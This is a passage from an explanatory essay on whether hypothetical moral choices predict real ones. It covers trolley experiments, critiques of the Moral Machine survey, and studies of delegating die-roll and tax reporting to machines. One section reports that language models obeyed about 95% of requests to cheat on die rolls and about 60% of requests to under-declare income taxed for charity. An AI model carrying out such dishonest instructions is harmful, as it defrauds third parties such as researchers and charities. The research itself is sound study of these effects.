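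Both sides also used a Bayesian analysis, which measures how much the data should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. Evans and Brandt found that the data raised the plausibility that the two links were exactly equal in strength by a factor of about 3.5. Bostyn and Roets found a factor of about 5 for the hypothesis that the questionnaire predicts imagined choices better than real ones, but they added that neither figure was strong enough to settle the question.

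The timing of the questionnaire is another problem. Students in the imagined group read about the mice right after rating ten similar dilemmas, and the description mentioned those dilemmas. Students in the real group waited one to two weeks between the questionnaire and the choice. People like to be consistent with what they have just said, so the questionnaire might have predicted the imagined choice better even if both groups had only imagined the mice. A fairer test would use the same delay for both groups.

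In another commentary, Plunkett and Greene looked for a link using a different measure. The students had also rated how appropriate it would be not to sacrifice anyone, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The resulting score was weakly associated with real behaviour, and the association was significant only on a one-sided test. Bostyn and Roets replied that this score discards information, because a student who finds both options appropriate gets the same score as one who finds neither appropriate.

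Plunkett and Greene objected more broadly that trolley dilemmas were designed for a different purpose. Researchers mostly use them to learn why the same people respond differently to different situations. For example, many people would divert a trolley with a lever but wouldn't push someone off a footbridge to stop it. A dilemma could reveal which features of a situation matter to people without predicting which person will act. Bostyn and Roets agreed that this use was valuable, but noted that Plunkett and Greene had cited studies in which trolley dilemmas revealed meaningful differences between people.

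### Judging an act and performing it

Most trolley studies ask whether an act is morally acceptable, but people may do things they consider wrong. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford criticised the mouse experiment for mixing up judgement and action. The questionnaire measured what people thought was appropriate, while the laboratory experiment recorded what students did. Nobody asked the students in the laboratory what they thought was right. If someone thought it was wrong to press but pressed anyway, even an accurate measure of their moral judgement could fail to predict their choice.

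Colman and colleagues had already run trolley experiments with real consequences and no deception. In one, five children in a Ugandan orphanage were each about to lose a meal the researchers had allocated to them. Participants could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. The table shows the percentage who clicked, or who predicted they would, alongside the results for the mice.

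| Decision | Imagined | Real | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one (Belgian students) | 66% | 84% | +18 points |
| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% | −11 points |
| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% | −24 points |

Real consequences made people more willing to sacrifice one for five when the victims were mice, and less willing when the victims were children. Adjusting every hypothetical result up or down by a standard amount would therefore be wrong. The Chinese participants firmly supported redirecting the loss when the question was hypothetical, but split almost evenly when the decision was real.

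Bostyn and Roets offered several reasons for the contrast. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained food overall whatever the participants did. The children were also on another continent and would not miss the meals for weeks. The mice, by contrast, were in the room, and the students expected the shock within seconds. These explanations are plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the species of the victims, the type of harm and the use of deception, so nobody can tell from the two results which difference reversed the effect.

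Colman and colleagues also tested whether a change in moral judgement produces a matching change in behaviour. Some participants could save five meals by clicking a switch. Others had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, as in the footbridge problem. More people judged the action permissible in the switch version, as is usual in hypothetical studies, but there was no significant difference in how many people took it. The researchers warned that this does not prove the two versions had equal effects on action. People who judged the action right were more likely to take it.

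Even judgements can change when a dilemma becomes real. In an experiment that Colman and colleagues describe, the victims were quiz contestants who could lose their winnings. Participants judged the action differently when they saw the situation than when they read about it. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) discuss two reasons why unusual scenarios might mislead. Everyday ways of thinking may work badly in a strange situation, or people may use other ways of thinking altogether. However, the team had earlier found the usual pattern of trolley judgements when the harm was the loss of a job, income or property, so the pattern doesn't depend on imagining deaths.

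Self-interest is another source of error. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) let participants keep money or give it up to spare another person electric shocks. Participants gave up less money when the choice was real than when it was imagined. To make the shocks believable, the researchers had participants meet the other person, see the room where the shocks would take place and receive a sample shock. They excluded anyone who expressed disbelief, and among the rest they found no significant link between belief and the amount of money kept.

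Colman and colleagues suggest that the hot-cold empathy gap may explain both this result and the mouse result. People who are calm find it hard to predict what they will do when frightened, upset or in pain. They also overestimate how bad a negative feeling will be. Someone imagining the mice may expect pressing the button to be unbearable, then discover that it isn't. The gap explains why predictions are often wrong, but it doesn't by itself show which way they will be wrong for a new decision, such as one about AI.

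A further commentary, by Białek and colleagues, questioned whether predicting behaviour should be the aim, because few people face anything like a trolley problem but almost everyone judges those who do. People use these judgements to decide whom to trust and whom to vote for. Bostyn and Roets agreed that hypothetical dilemmas are useful for studying such judgements, but thought real dilemmas were more common than Białek and colleagues allowed, citing the white lie, which sets an active wrong against a greater good.

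### Real shocks to people

Bostyn later ran a version of the experiment with human volunteers and real shocks, described in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two were about to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could do nothing, or walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to send the shock to that person instead.

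Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues first reported this work in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024). The later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), covers 794 people in two studies. The first study varied how close participants were to the people who might be shocked, and the second varied those people's gender. Neither factor significantly affected participants' choices.

This time, answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did predict real behaviour. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his account for general readers. Either would fit within the wide range from the mouse experiment, which may have missed a weak link. The new result therefore doesn't show that hypothetical answers predict behaviour better when the harm is to humans rather than mice.

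After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same people. About a third changed their decision, mainly to share the pain more fairly. For example, someone who had sent the shock to the single volunteer might now let the pair take it. According to Bostyn, participants' first choice did not predict their second.

When one option is popular, two thirds of participants can repeat their choice even if the first choice doesn't predict the second. Suppose 79% of people press the button on each occasion, and nobody's first choice affects their second. Then about 17% (0.79 × 0.21) press the first time but not the second, and about 17% do the reverse. About a third of people therefore switch, and the other two thirds repeat their choice.

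If one real choice can't predict the next, we shouldn't expect a questionnaire to predict either one precisely. Part of the reason may be that a person has no fixed tendency to sacrifice one person for two. But the second choice didn't exactly repeat the first. Although the numbers of people on each side were the same, some volunteers had already suffered and others had not, so participants had a new reason to care who was on which side.

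Participants also gave reasons that trolley studies usually ignore. Some thought that two people in pain would at least have each other's company. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Someone who does nothing for either reason hasn't applied a rule against causing harm. In a hypothetical dilemma with only two options, all of them would give the same answer, but a researcher would need to know their reasons to predict what they would do in a different situation.

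### Predictions across several years

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested whether hypothetical answers predict choices made years later with real money at stake. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new task, bags of money replaced the people on the tracks. Each bag represented another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley would destroy the bonuses on whichever track it took. Dickinson randomly selected which scenario would count and who in each group would decide for the others. The decision-maker's own bonus was safe.

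People whose earlier answers had always minimised deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses throughout the new task. This is evidence that answers to imaginary dilemmas reveal something lasting about a person. But both sets of dilemmas included easy cases, such as one with bonuses on the main track and nothing on the other. Anyone paying attention would pull the lever there unless they wanted others to lose money, so some of the difference may reflect carefulness or goodwill. When Dickinson counted only the dilemmas with unequal numbers and a victim on each track, the difference fell to 7 points, just short of significance on a one-sided test.

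Dickinson's earlier work had linked traits such as psychopathy and narcissism to choices in the hypothetical dilemmas. Those links didn't appear in the new task, even though Dickinson had deliberately recruited many people with extreme scores. Bostyn and colleagues had similarly found that students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone in hypothetical dilemmas, but no more willing to shock the single mouse. Perhaps these traits affect how people answer questions about sacrifice more than how they act.

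Evidence from other kinds of decision is more favourable to hypothetical questions. A 2009 meta-analysis by Balliet, Parks and Joireman combined 82 studies of social dilemmas, in which each person's best choice is bad for the group. A hypothetical measure of people's altruism predicted their behaviour in both real and hypothetical dilemmas.

### Averages and individuals

Hypothetical answers can be wrong about how many people will do something and about which people will do it. These errors are independent. In both rows of the table below, 100 people say whether they would press a button and then face the real choice.

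| | Said yes, pressed | Said yes, didn't press | Said no, pressed | Said no, didn't press | Total who said yes | Total who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average, useful prediction | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Right average, useless prediction | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 60 | 60 |

In the first row, the survey underestimates pressing by 20 points, but it still helps predict who will press, because everyone who said yes pressed, compared with half of those who said no. In the second row, the survey gets the total exactly right, but 60% of each group pressed (36 of the 60 people who said yes and 24 of the 40 who said no), so someone's answer doesn't help predict what they will do.

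The mouse experiment gives fairly good evidence that hypothetical answers get the average real choice wrong. It gives weak evidence that they fail to predict what each person would do, because no student answered the mouse dilemma in both forms. The experiments with human shocks and with money bags followed the same people from imagined dilemmas to real ones, and they suggest that imagined choices predict real ones to some degree, but not strongly.

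A survey experiment usually aims to measure the effect of a treatment, so it also matters whether that effect would appear in real behaviour. Suppose one version of a vignette raises the share who say yes from 40% to 50%. The share who actually do it might rise from 60% to 70%, in which case the survey has the wrong averages but the right effect. It might also stay at 60% under both versions. Colman and colleagues' work with the photograph and the switch suggests this can happen, since changing the dilemma clearly affected moral judgements but had no detectable effect on actions.

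### What an AI vignette can support

We can't infer from the 38% who authorised a strike on a rival state's AI how many people would order a real one. In the trolley experiments, imagined and real choices differed by 11 to 24 points, in both directions. Those figures can't serve as a margin of error for the strike, because they come from decisions about mice and meals, and the gap for a military attack could be much larger. A leader would have advisers, intelligence of doubtful quality and other ways to put pressure on the rival, and would expect the order to lead to retaliation and perhaps deaths.

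The vignette is a better guide to what the public would accept. Białek and colleagues' argument applies because voters would judge a strike from a distance, with incomplete information and without having to carry it out. But they would form their opinion after seeing the damage and hearing politicians argue about it. The human-shock experiment also suggests that people who approved of one strike might oppose the next because the same country had already suffered, even if the danger from its AI was identical. A researcher could test this by describing an earlier strike to half of the participants.

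Comparisons within a vignette study are usually more reliable than the percentages. If researchers randomly vary how certain the intelligence is, and more participants authorise the strike when it is certain, then certainty affects whether people say they would authorise one. Concluding that it would affect a real decision requires further evidence, such as evidence from officials who made similar choices in past crises. Claims about which types of people favour a strike need particular care, because personality traits predicted imagined sacrifices in the trolley studies but not real ones.

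A survey can test claims about how worried people are more directly than claims about what they would do. Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe had argued that such warnings distract the public from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not become less worried about those harms after reading about catastrophe, which is evidence against the argument as it applies to individual worry. But the critics might also mean that the warnings take up newspaper space, research funding or legislators' time. These are limited, so a legislature could neglect immediate harms even if every voter remained just as worried about them.

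## What did the Moral Machine's forced choices measure?

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Its users' choices had no real consequences, so the doubts about hypothetical trolley dilemmas apply to it too. But one of the main criticisms is that users could choose between only two outcomes.

### From clicks to an average

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part. Each dilemma showed a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Users answered the question "What should the self-driving car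 do?" by clicking on an outcome.

A session contained 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six attributes twice each: age, gender, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives. In an age dilemma, the software matched each character on one side with an older character of the same gender on the other. It also randomly varied which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

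This random variation let the researchers separate the effects of the attributes. The younger group sometimes crossed illegally and sometimes legally, so over millions of dilemmas the effect of the law cancels out of the comparison between young and old. For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect, which is the probability that users spared a group with one version of the attribute minus the probability that they spared a group with the other version. For age it was 0.49. Users always spared exactly one of the two groups, so the two probabilities add up to 1. This means they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, or about 53% to 47%.

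Users most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people.

An average of this kind doesn't show how many people hold a view. An effect of 0.49 could mean that every user spared the younger group about three times in four. It could also mean that 49% of users always spared the younger group, while the majority, 51%, ignored age and so spared the younger group half the time (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745).

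The size of the effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers included. In the age dilemmas they analysed, a younger group always faced an older one. Awad and colleagues note that the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species would have been about half as large if they had given equal weight to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides. The participants were also mostly men (about 70%). Reweighting the American answers to match the US population's age, gender, income and education barely changed the strongest effects, but it can't correct for differences between the women who visited the website and those who never did.

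### What the researchers wanted the data for

Awad and colleagues wanted to measure what the public expects of driverless cars and to start a worldwide conversation about it. They warned policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer, and said they did not endorse valuing some people above others. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad called the project's original purpose purely descriptive.

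The 2018 article is more ambitious in places. It suggests that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for machine ethics, and it looks forward to machines that unerringly follow the moral preferences a community has agreed on. These passages gave some encouragement to readers who took the results as draft rules for machines.

Using the Moral Machine's results to write rules for self-driving cars requires inferring what people prefer from what they clicked, then inferring what cars should do from those preferences. A flawless survey would settle the first inference, which is empirical, but would leave the second entirely open because it is normative.

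### The missing option

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether a car should save a young person or an elderly one, and they must pick one. Sixty choose the young person, and a newspaper reports that most people want cars to favour the young. The researcher then asks the same people again but adds the option of treating the two equally, and 70 choose it. The table shows one way both results could be true.

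| Answer when equal treatment is an option | Saved the young person when forced | Saved the elderly person when forced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat them equally | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Save the young person | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Save the elderly person | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Only 24 people want the car to favour the young. The other 36 who chose the young person wanted equal treatment and had no way to say so. We can't even tell from the forced answers whether more people want the car to favour the young or the elderly. The answers would be the same if all 60 people who saved the young person wanted equal treatment, along with 10 of the 40 who saved the elderly one. In that case, 30 people would want the car to favour the elderly and none would want it to favour the young.

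A person can sincerely believe that cars should ignore age and, without changing their mind, still save the child when forced to choose between a child and an older person. Their answer is a tie-breaker, which would be useful to a legislator who had only the same two choices. But legislators can also forbid cars to take age into account, as Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already proposed in 2017.

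Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people answer differently when they can choose to treat lives equally. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two sets of questions about how to program driverless cars. One group had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. The other group could also choose to treat the two lives equally, and overwhelmingly did. For gender, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women, but 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer for all eight attributes except the number of lives.

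In *Reply to* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy and attract fewer people. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the two studies on half of the questions. The second study also used a different pool of participants, so the wording may not explain the whole fall.

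Equal treatment doesn't determine what a car should do either. If a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man, the car must still hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced the vague third option with three definite rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of the 102 participants judged all three rules for age, gender and social status. Staying on course was the most popular, with 76% choosing it over favouring either person, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation.

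The table compares support for ignoring age and gender under the three wordings.

| Third option | Ignore age | Ignore gender |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| Follow a stated rule (Paulo and colleagues, average of three rules) | 41.2% | 89.5% |

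The result for gender holds under every wording, so the Moral Machine doesn't show that people want cars to favour women. The result for age changed once the third option spelled out how the car would choose its victim, and most answers then favoured saving the child. With only 102 participants, the margin of error is up to about 10 points either way, so the true figure could be close to an even split. Still, many people clearly want cars to favour children even when they can choose a neutral rule.

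Bigman and Gray also asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions were based only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and the other's were also based on age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. This question was itself a forced choice, and it bundled the personal features together. Someone who wanted cars to protect children but was appalled by the idea of favouring the rich would probably have chosen the first car.

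Awad and colleagues also argued that users who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it in their own answers, and that the age effect would have disappeared if millions had done so. But it would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age. As the earlier calculation shows, the effect could still have been 0.49 if 51% of users, or more than a million people, had ignored it.

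Their other reply used unpublished data. After finishing a session, users could open a page with one slider for each attribute. The slider for age, for example, ran from saving younger lives to saving older lives, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the settings confirmed strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. Users most often chose equality for gender and fitness, where the Moral Machine had found only weak preferences. They also set the social status slider to equality, though they had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues accepted that this gap showed the value of letting people state a preference for equality.

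The sliders are good evidence that the preference for the young is more than a product of forced choice, but they probably exaggerate it. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the forced choices they had just made. People tend to stay near a starting point and try to appear consistent. A fairer test would start every slider in the middle and show the sliders to some users before their first dilemma.

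### Contrived crashes and laughing participants

Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that dilemmas like these are too contrived to guide engineering. Awad and colleagues concede that it was technologically unrealistic to present characters as certain to be adults or children and certain to live or die, but they say this was necessary to keep the project manageable. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* adds that the starkest form of the dilemma is rare, and that driverless cars may make it rarer by being safer.

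Awad and colleagues respond that society needs to agree on a rule however rarely cars will use it. They also point out that cars will have to divide risk between road users even when nobody is certain to be hurt. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic. The second point is a better reason to study public attitudes, but the Moral Machine's users always chose between certain deaths, so their answers can't show how much extra risk to a driver they would accept to make a cyclist slightly safer.

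Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) object to the empirical step. Their article, *Revisiting External Validity*, appeared before the Moral Machine and dealt with trolley problems and similar dilemmas. They worry that such dilemmas lack three kinds of realism. Participants may not take them seriously (experimental realism), the events don't resemble anything in participants' lives (mundane realism), and participants may not use the mental processes they use in real moral situations (psychological realism). When the researchers surveyed undergraduates, 63% reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge version of the trolley problem, and 33% at the switch version.

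Philosophers had partly intended these stories to be entertaining. Philippa Foot used hers to help readers compare moral principles. Humour does no harm in that kind of argument, but it may in an experiment, because research suggests that people who find a situation funny treat it as removed from real concerns.

The Moral Machine seems open to the same worry. It was presented as a game, with cartoon icons for victims, and it invited users to share their results with friends. But laughing a little at a story doesn't prove that someone answered carelessly, and Bauman and colleagues' survey didn't involve the Moral Machine. There is also some evidence that inattention didn't create the Moral Machine's results. The characters' attributes had larger effects on the choices of users who clicked a button to read a full description of the characters and their fates. If careless clicking had produced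 the preferences, they should have been weaker among these users. However, these users chose to read the descriptions, so they may have differed from others in more than attention.

Bauman and colleagues accept such dilemmas but want researchers to stop relying on them exclusively. Their concern matters most when someone uses the data to predict how people will feel. A person who calmly sacrifices an elderly cartoon figure may respond very differently to a news report about an elderly neighbour. Later researchers have tried to make driving dilemmas more realistic, sometimes with virtual reality.

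### One driver's choice and a rule for every car

A Moral Machine user judges one crash at a time, but a manufacturer writes software for every car it sells. As Jaques puts it in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". She thinks the right question is what kind of world a rule would create if every car followed it.

Her main example is a supermarket car park full of driverless cars that always spare children at the expense of the elderly. Children could run around safely, but old people could no longer go shopping without risking their lives. Similarly, if cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, it would be safest for everyone to walk in the road. A rule that cars may hit jaywalkers to save others would amount to a death penalty for a minor offence.

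The point about policy holds even though the car park example is exaggerated, since a car at parking speed can nearly always brake. Suppose a country has 100 crashes a year in which a car must hit either a child or an elderly person. If cars choose at random, about 50 elderly people die. If every car follows the majority's preference and spares the child, all 100 victims are elderly, even though users spared the older group in about a quarter of the Moral Machine's age dilemmas. Even people who lean towards saving the child might reject a policy that places the entire risk on one group.

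People thinking about policy can also consider options that no crash scenario includes. Jaques suggests guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines, which would prevent some of the dilemmas.

Bigman and Gray's experiment shows that asking about policy is not enough to change people's answers much. Their questions were about how to program cars in general, but participants who had only two options still gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's users. The questions didn't describe what would happen once thousands of cars followed the same rule, so they didn't test Jaques's proposal. A researcher could test it by showing half of the participants the yearly deaths in each age group under each rule before they answer.

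### From preferences to policy

Paulo and colleagues cite several writers, including John Harris in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), who question whether lay people's preferences should inform policies on whom cars should favour. The objection is that popularity alone doesn't justify a rule, even if a perfect survey found that most people want cars to favour the young. Jaques makes a similar point when she notes that the US Constitution protects minorities from the majority.

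Some researchers have tried to use Moral Machine responses to automate ethical decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 users. Its method learns a model of each voter's preferences and combines these models into one. A car could then score each possible outcome by multiplying its features by the combined model's weights and adding the results, and choose the outcome with the highest score. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds that this kind of averaging has fairness problems when a population contains groups with different preferences.

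*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a more basic difficulty. People's preferences are facts, and combining millions of them produces only another fact about what people want. A conclusion about what a car ought to do also needs a moral premise, such as that cars should do whatever most people prefer. Bigman and Gray show why few would accept that premise without limits. If the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. The Moral Machine's researchers left race out, so they made a moral judgement about which preferences to count before collecting any responses.

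Researchers can adopt the same premise without noticing when they grade AI systems against the human averages. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Moral Machine as "a validated instrument for measuring moral preferences" and measures how far language models' choices are from the human average on all nine attributes. Other things being equal, a model that ignored gender and social status would score worse than one that shared the users' bias towards executives.

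Defenders of the Moral Machine can accept all this, because public attitudes may inform a policy without dictating it. *What should AI see?* (2022) argues that surveys serve an ethical purpose by including the wider public in deliberation. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* presents the research as a way for manufacturers and regulators to learn what might undermine trust in driverless cars. A well-justified rule won't protect anyone if people refuse to buy the cars or share the road with them.

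The experiment also found cultural differences that would be hard to detect in a smaller study. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three broad clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern one, which included Latin America. Countries that were culturally closer to the United States on an independent survey also gave answers more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries, a pattern that random clicking wouldn't produce.

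But forced choice makes the differences hard to interpret. Suppose the age effect is 0.30 in two countries. In one, 65% of people always save the younger group and 35% always save the older. In the other, 30% always save the younger group and 70% ignore age. The first country is deeply divided, while most people in the second would be content with a law against considering age. A regulator would need to distinguish these cases, and she could do so if the experiment included a third answer for people who ignore age.

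Surveys can also help regulators anticipate how the public will react to a rule, if they look beyond the most popular answer. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices a child, and they advise policymakers who give children no priority to prepare an explanation. Yet a rule that favours children could also cause a backlash. Paulo and colleagues describe experiments by De Freitas and Cikara in which people were morally outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group, even one they didn't favour. People were less outraged when the car chose at random.

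## What can games played for small sums show about AI risk?

Moral Machine users chose whom a car should hit, but their choices had no consequences for anyone. Economists usually avoid this weakness by paying participants according to their choices. Participants can then lose money by taking a risk, and may have to give some up to behave decently. Payment gives them a reason to think about the task, and it means that choosing an answer to look good can cost them money.

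The sums in these games are small, usually a few pounds at most, and losing them is a different kind of harm from those that make people worry about AI. A player who loses a bonus loses money they didn't have before the game, whereas the victim of a dangerous AI system might lose their savings or their life.

How much the small sums matter depends on how the game relates to the behaviour being studied. Someone who lies to a researcher for 3 cents has still been dishonest, however trivial the lie. But clicking a button labelled UNSAFE merely represents unsafe development, so the click is informative only if the game contains whatever drives such decisions in real companies. Recent experiments on delegating to machines measured real dishonesty, while the choices in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race only represent development decisions.

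### Asking a machine to lie

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and, for each one, earned as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. Someone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying.

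In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple algorithm report for them, each instructing it in a different way. The table shows roughly how many people cheated in each group, including those who inflated only some reports.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Cheated |
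|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | Every report matched the roll | 5% |
| A machine, following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | Every number matched | 25% |
| A machine, learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train it | Chose the set with accurate reports | 50% |
| A machine, pursuing a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Chose "maximize accuracy" | 85% |

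The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Behavioral AI Safety & Ethics* reports that 87.6% of people cheated with the dial in one experiment. In a second study, 596 people could delegate or report the rolls themselves, while another 205 had to report them. About half of those with a choice delegated, regardless of the kind of instruction available, and the people who delegated cheated at almost the same rates as in the first study.

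The first study randomly assigned people to a form of instruction, so it is strong evidence that the form changed how many people cheated. The second study is weaker evidence because it compares only people who chose to delegate, and different kinds of people may have chosen to do so in each group. The two studies' similar results suggest that any such difference had little effect.

### Why did the dial lead to more cheating?

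Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to tell the machine to report a 1 as a 6. With the dial, they can ask for profit, leave the machine to work out how to get it, and tell themselves that they never asked for a lie.

This explanation fits the order of the results but doesn't account for all of them. A false rule is about as explicit as a false report, yet five times as many people cheated when writing rules as when reporting, which the researchers hadn't expected. Participants' answers to questions about guilt, responsibility and other moral emotions also showed no clear pattern. So the experiment shows that the form of instruction matters, but it is weaker evidence for any particular explanation of why.

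The dial itself may have inflated the figure. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would be counted as dishonest six times in seven, or 86% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate the researchers observed. The match doesn't prove that participants were careless, but neither of the researchers' checks rules it out. The results stayed much the same when they changed the labels at the ends of the dial, and the main findings held when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Random settings would also produce high numbers, whatever the labels. A better check would be to pay another group a fixed sum whatever the machine reported and see how many still moved the dial away from accuracy, since they couldn't be doing it for the money.

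It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to machines. A manager can deny responsibility in much the same way by telling an employee to hit a sales target and not asking how. Nobody in these two studies gave a vague goal to a human assistant, so the results can't show whether people are more tempted to give vague instructions to a machine than to a person.

### Written instructions and a tax for charity

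Most people instruct AI systems in ordinary language, not with a dial. In a third study, 390 participants reported die rolls themselves and wrote instructions for a person and for a chatbot to report them. Participants later said they had wanted some cheating in about 25% of the instructions. That is close to the rate for rules and far below the rate for the dial. Independent readers classified about 40% of the instructions as dishonest, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. The study found no good evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

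People and language models differed in how they carried out the instructions. The researchers paid 975 people to report rolls as the writers of the instructions had intended, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. Even so, across this study and a later one, people obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. Four language models, all released in 2023 or 2024, obeyed about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task. Newer models may behave differently, but delegating to models like these could increase dishonesty even if people's intentions stayed the same, because the models refuse dishonest requests less often than people do.

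Only the research team lost money when participants inflated their die rolls. Some participants may have felt that a university offering cash for unverified numbers was inviting them to cheat. In the later tax study, cheating had a more sympathetic victim. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so every dollar they hid saved them 35 cents and cost the charity the same. On average, participants rated their support for the Red Cross at 5.7 out of 7.

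In the 695 responses analysed, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. The gap was statistically significant but small, and readers who judged the written instructions saw no difference between those for machines and those for people. Köbis and colleagues note that even two percentage points could matter to a government taxing millions of people. Language models again complied more than people did, though with only about 60% of the requests for full cheating.

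The tax study therefore shows that some people will ask an assistant to cheat a charity. But its participants gave only written instructions, so nobody knows whether the most striking result, in which 85% turned a dial towards profit, would hold if the money came from the Red Cross.

Other games suggest that the effect of involving a machine depends on the task. Alekseev and Strobel describe one in which participants divided money while sharing the decision with either a person or a computer. The researchers expected those paired with a computer to feel more responsible and behave less selfishly, but found no such difference. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegating to artificial agents made people behave in ways that were better for the group, the opposite of the effect in the die-roll studies. In a collective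 risk dilemma, each member of a group decides how much to pay towards a common target, and if the group misses it, everyone may lose their remaining money. The die-roll studies therefore don't show that handing decisions to machines makes people behave worse in general.

### From 25 cents to a serious fraud

Köbis and colleagues cite evidence that the die-roll task predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. The task therefore probably measures something about honesty, and not just how people behave in games. Few toy decisions in AI research have such support.

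The evidence shows that people who cheat on the task are more likely to cheat elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how many people will cheat elsewhere. It also comes from versions in which people reported their own rolls. The cited studies didn't test whether someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" would use real software in the same way.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* relates the results to AI systems that manage investments, screen job applicants and fill out tax forms. In those settings, cheating could bring in thousands of dollars, but it could also lead to an audit, a lawsuit or a prison sentence. The experiment had neither rewards that large nor any threat of punishment, so the 85% figure can't be used to predict how many people would use an AI system to commit tax fraud.

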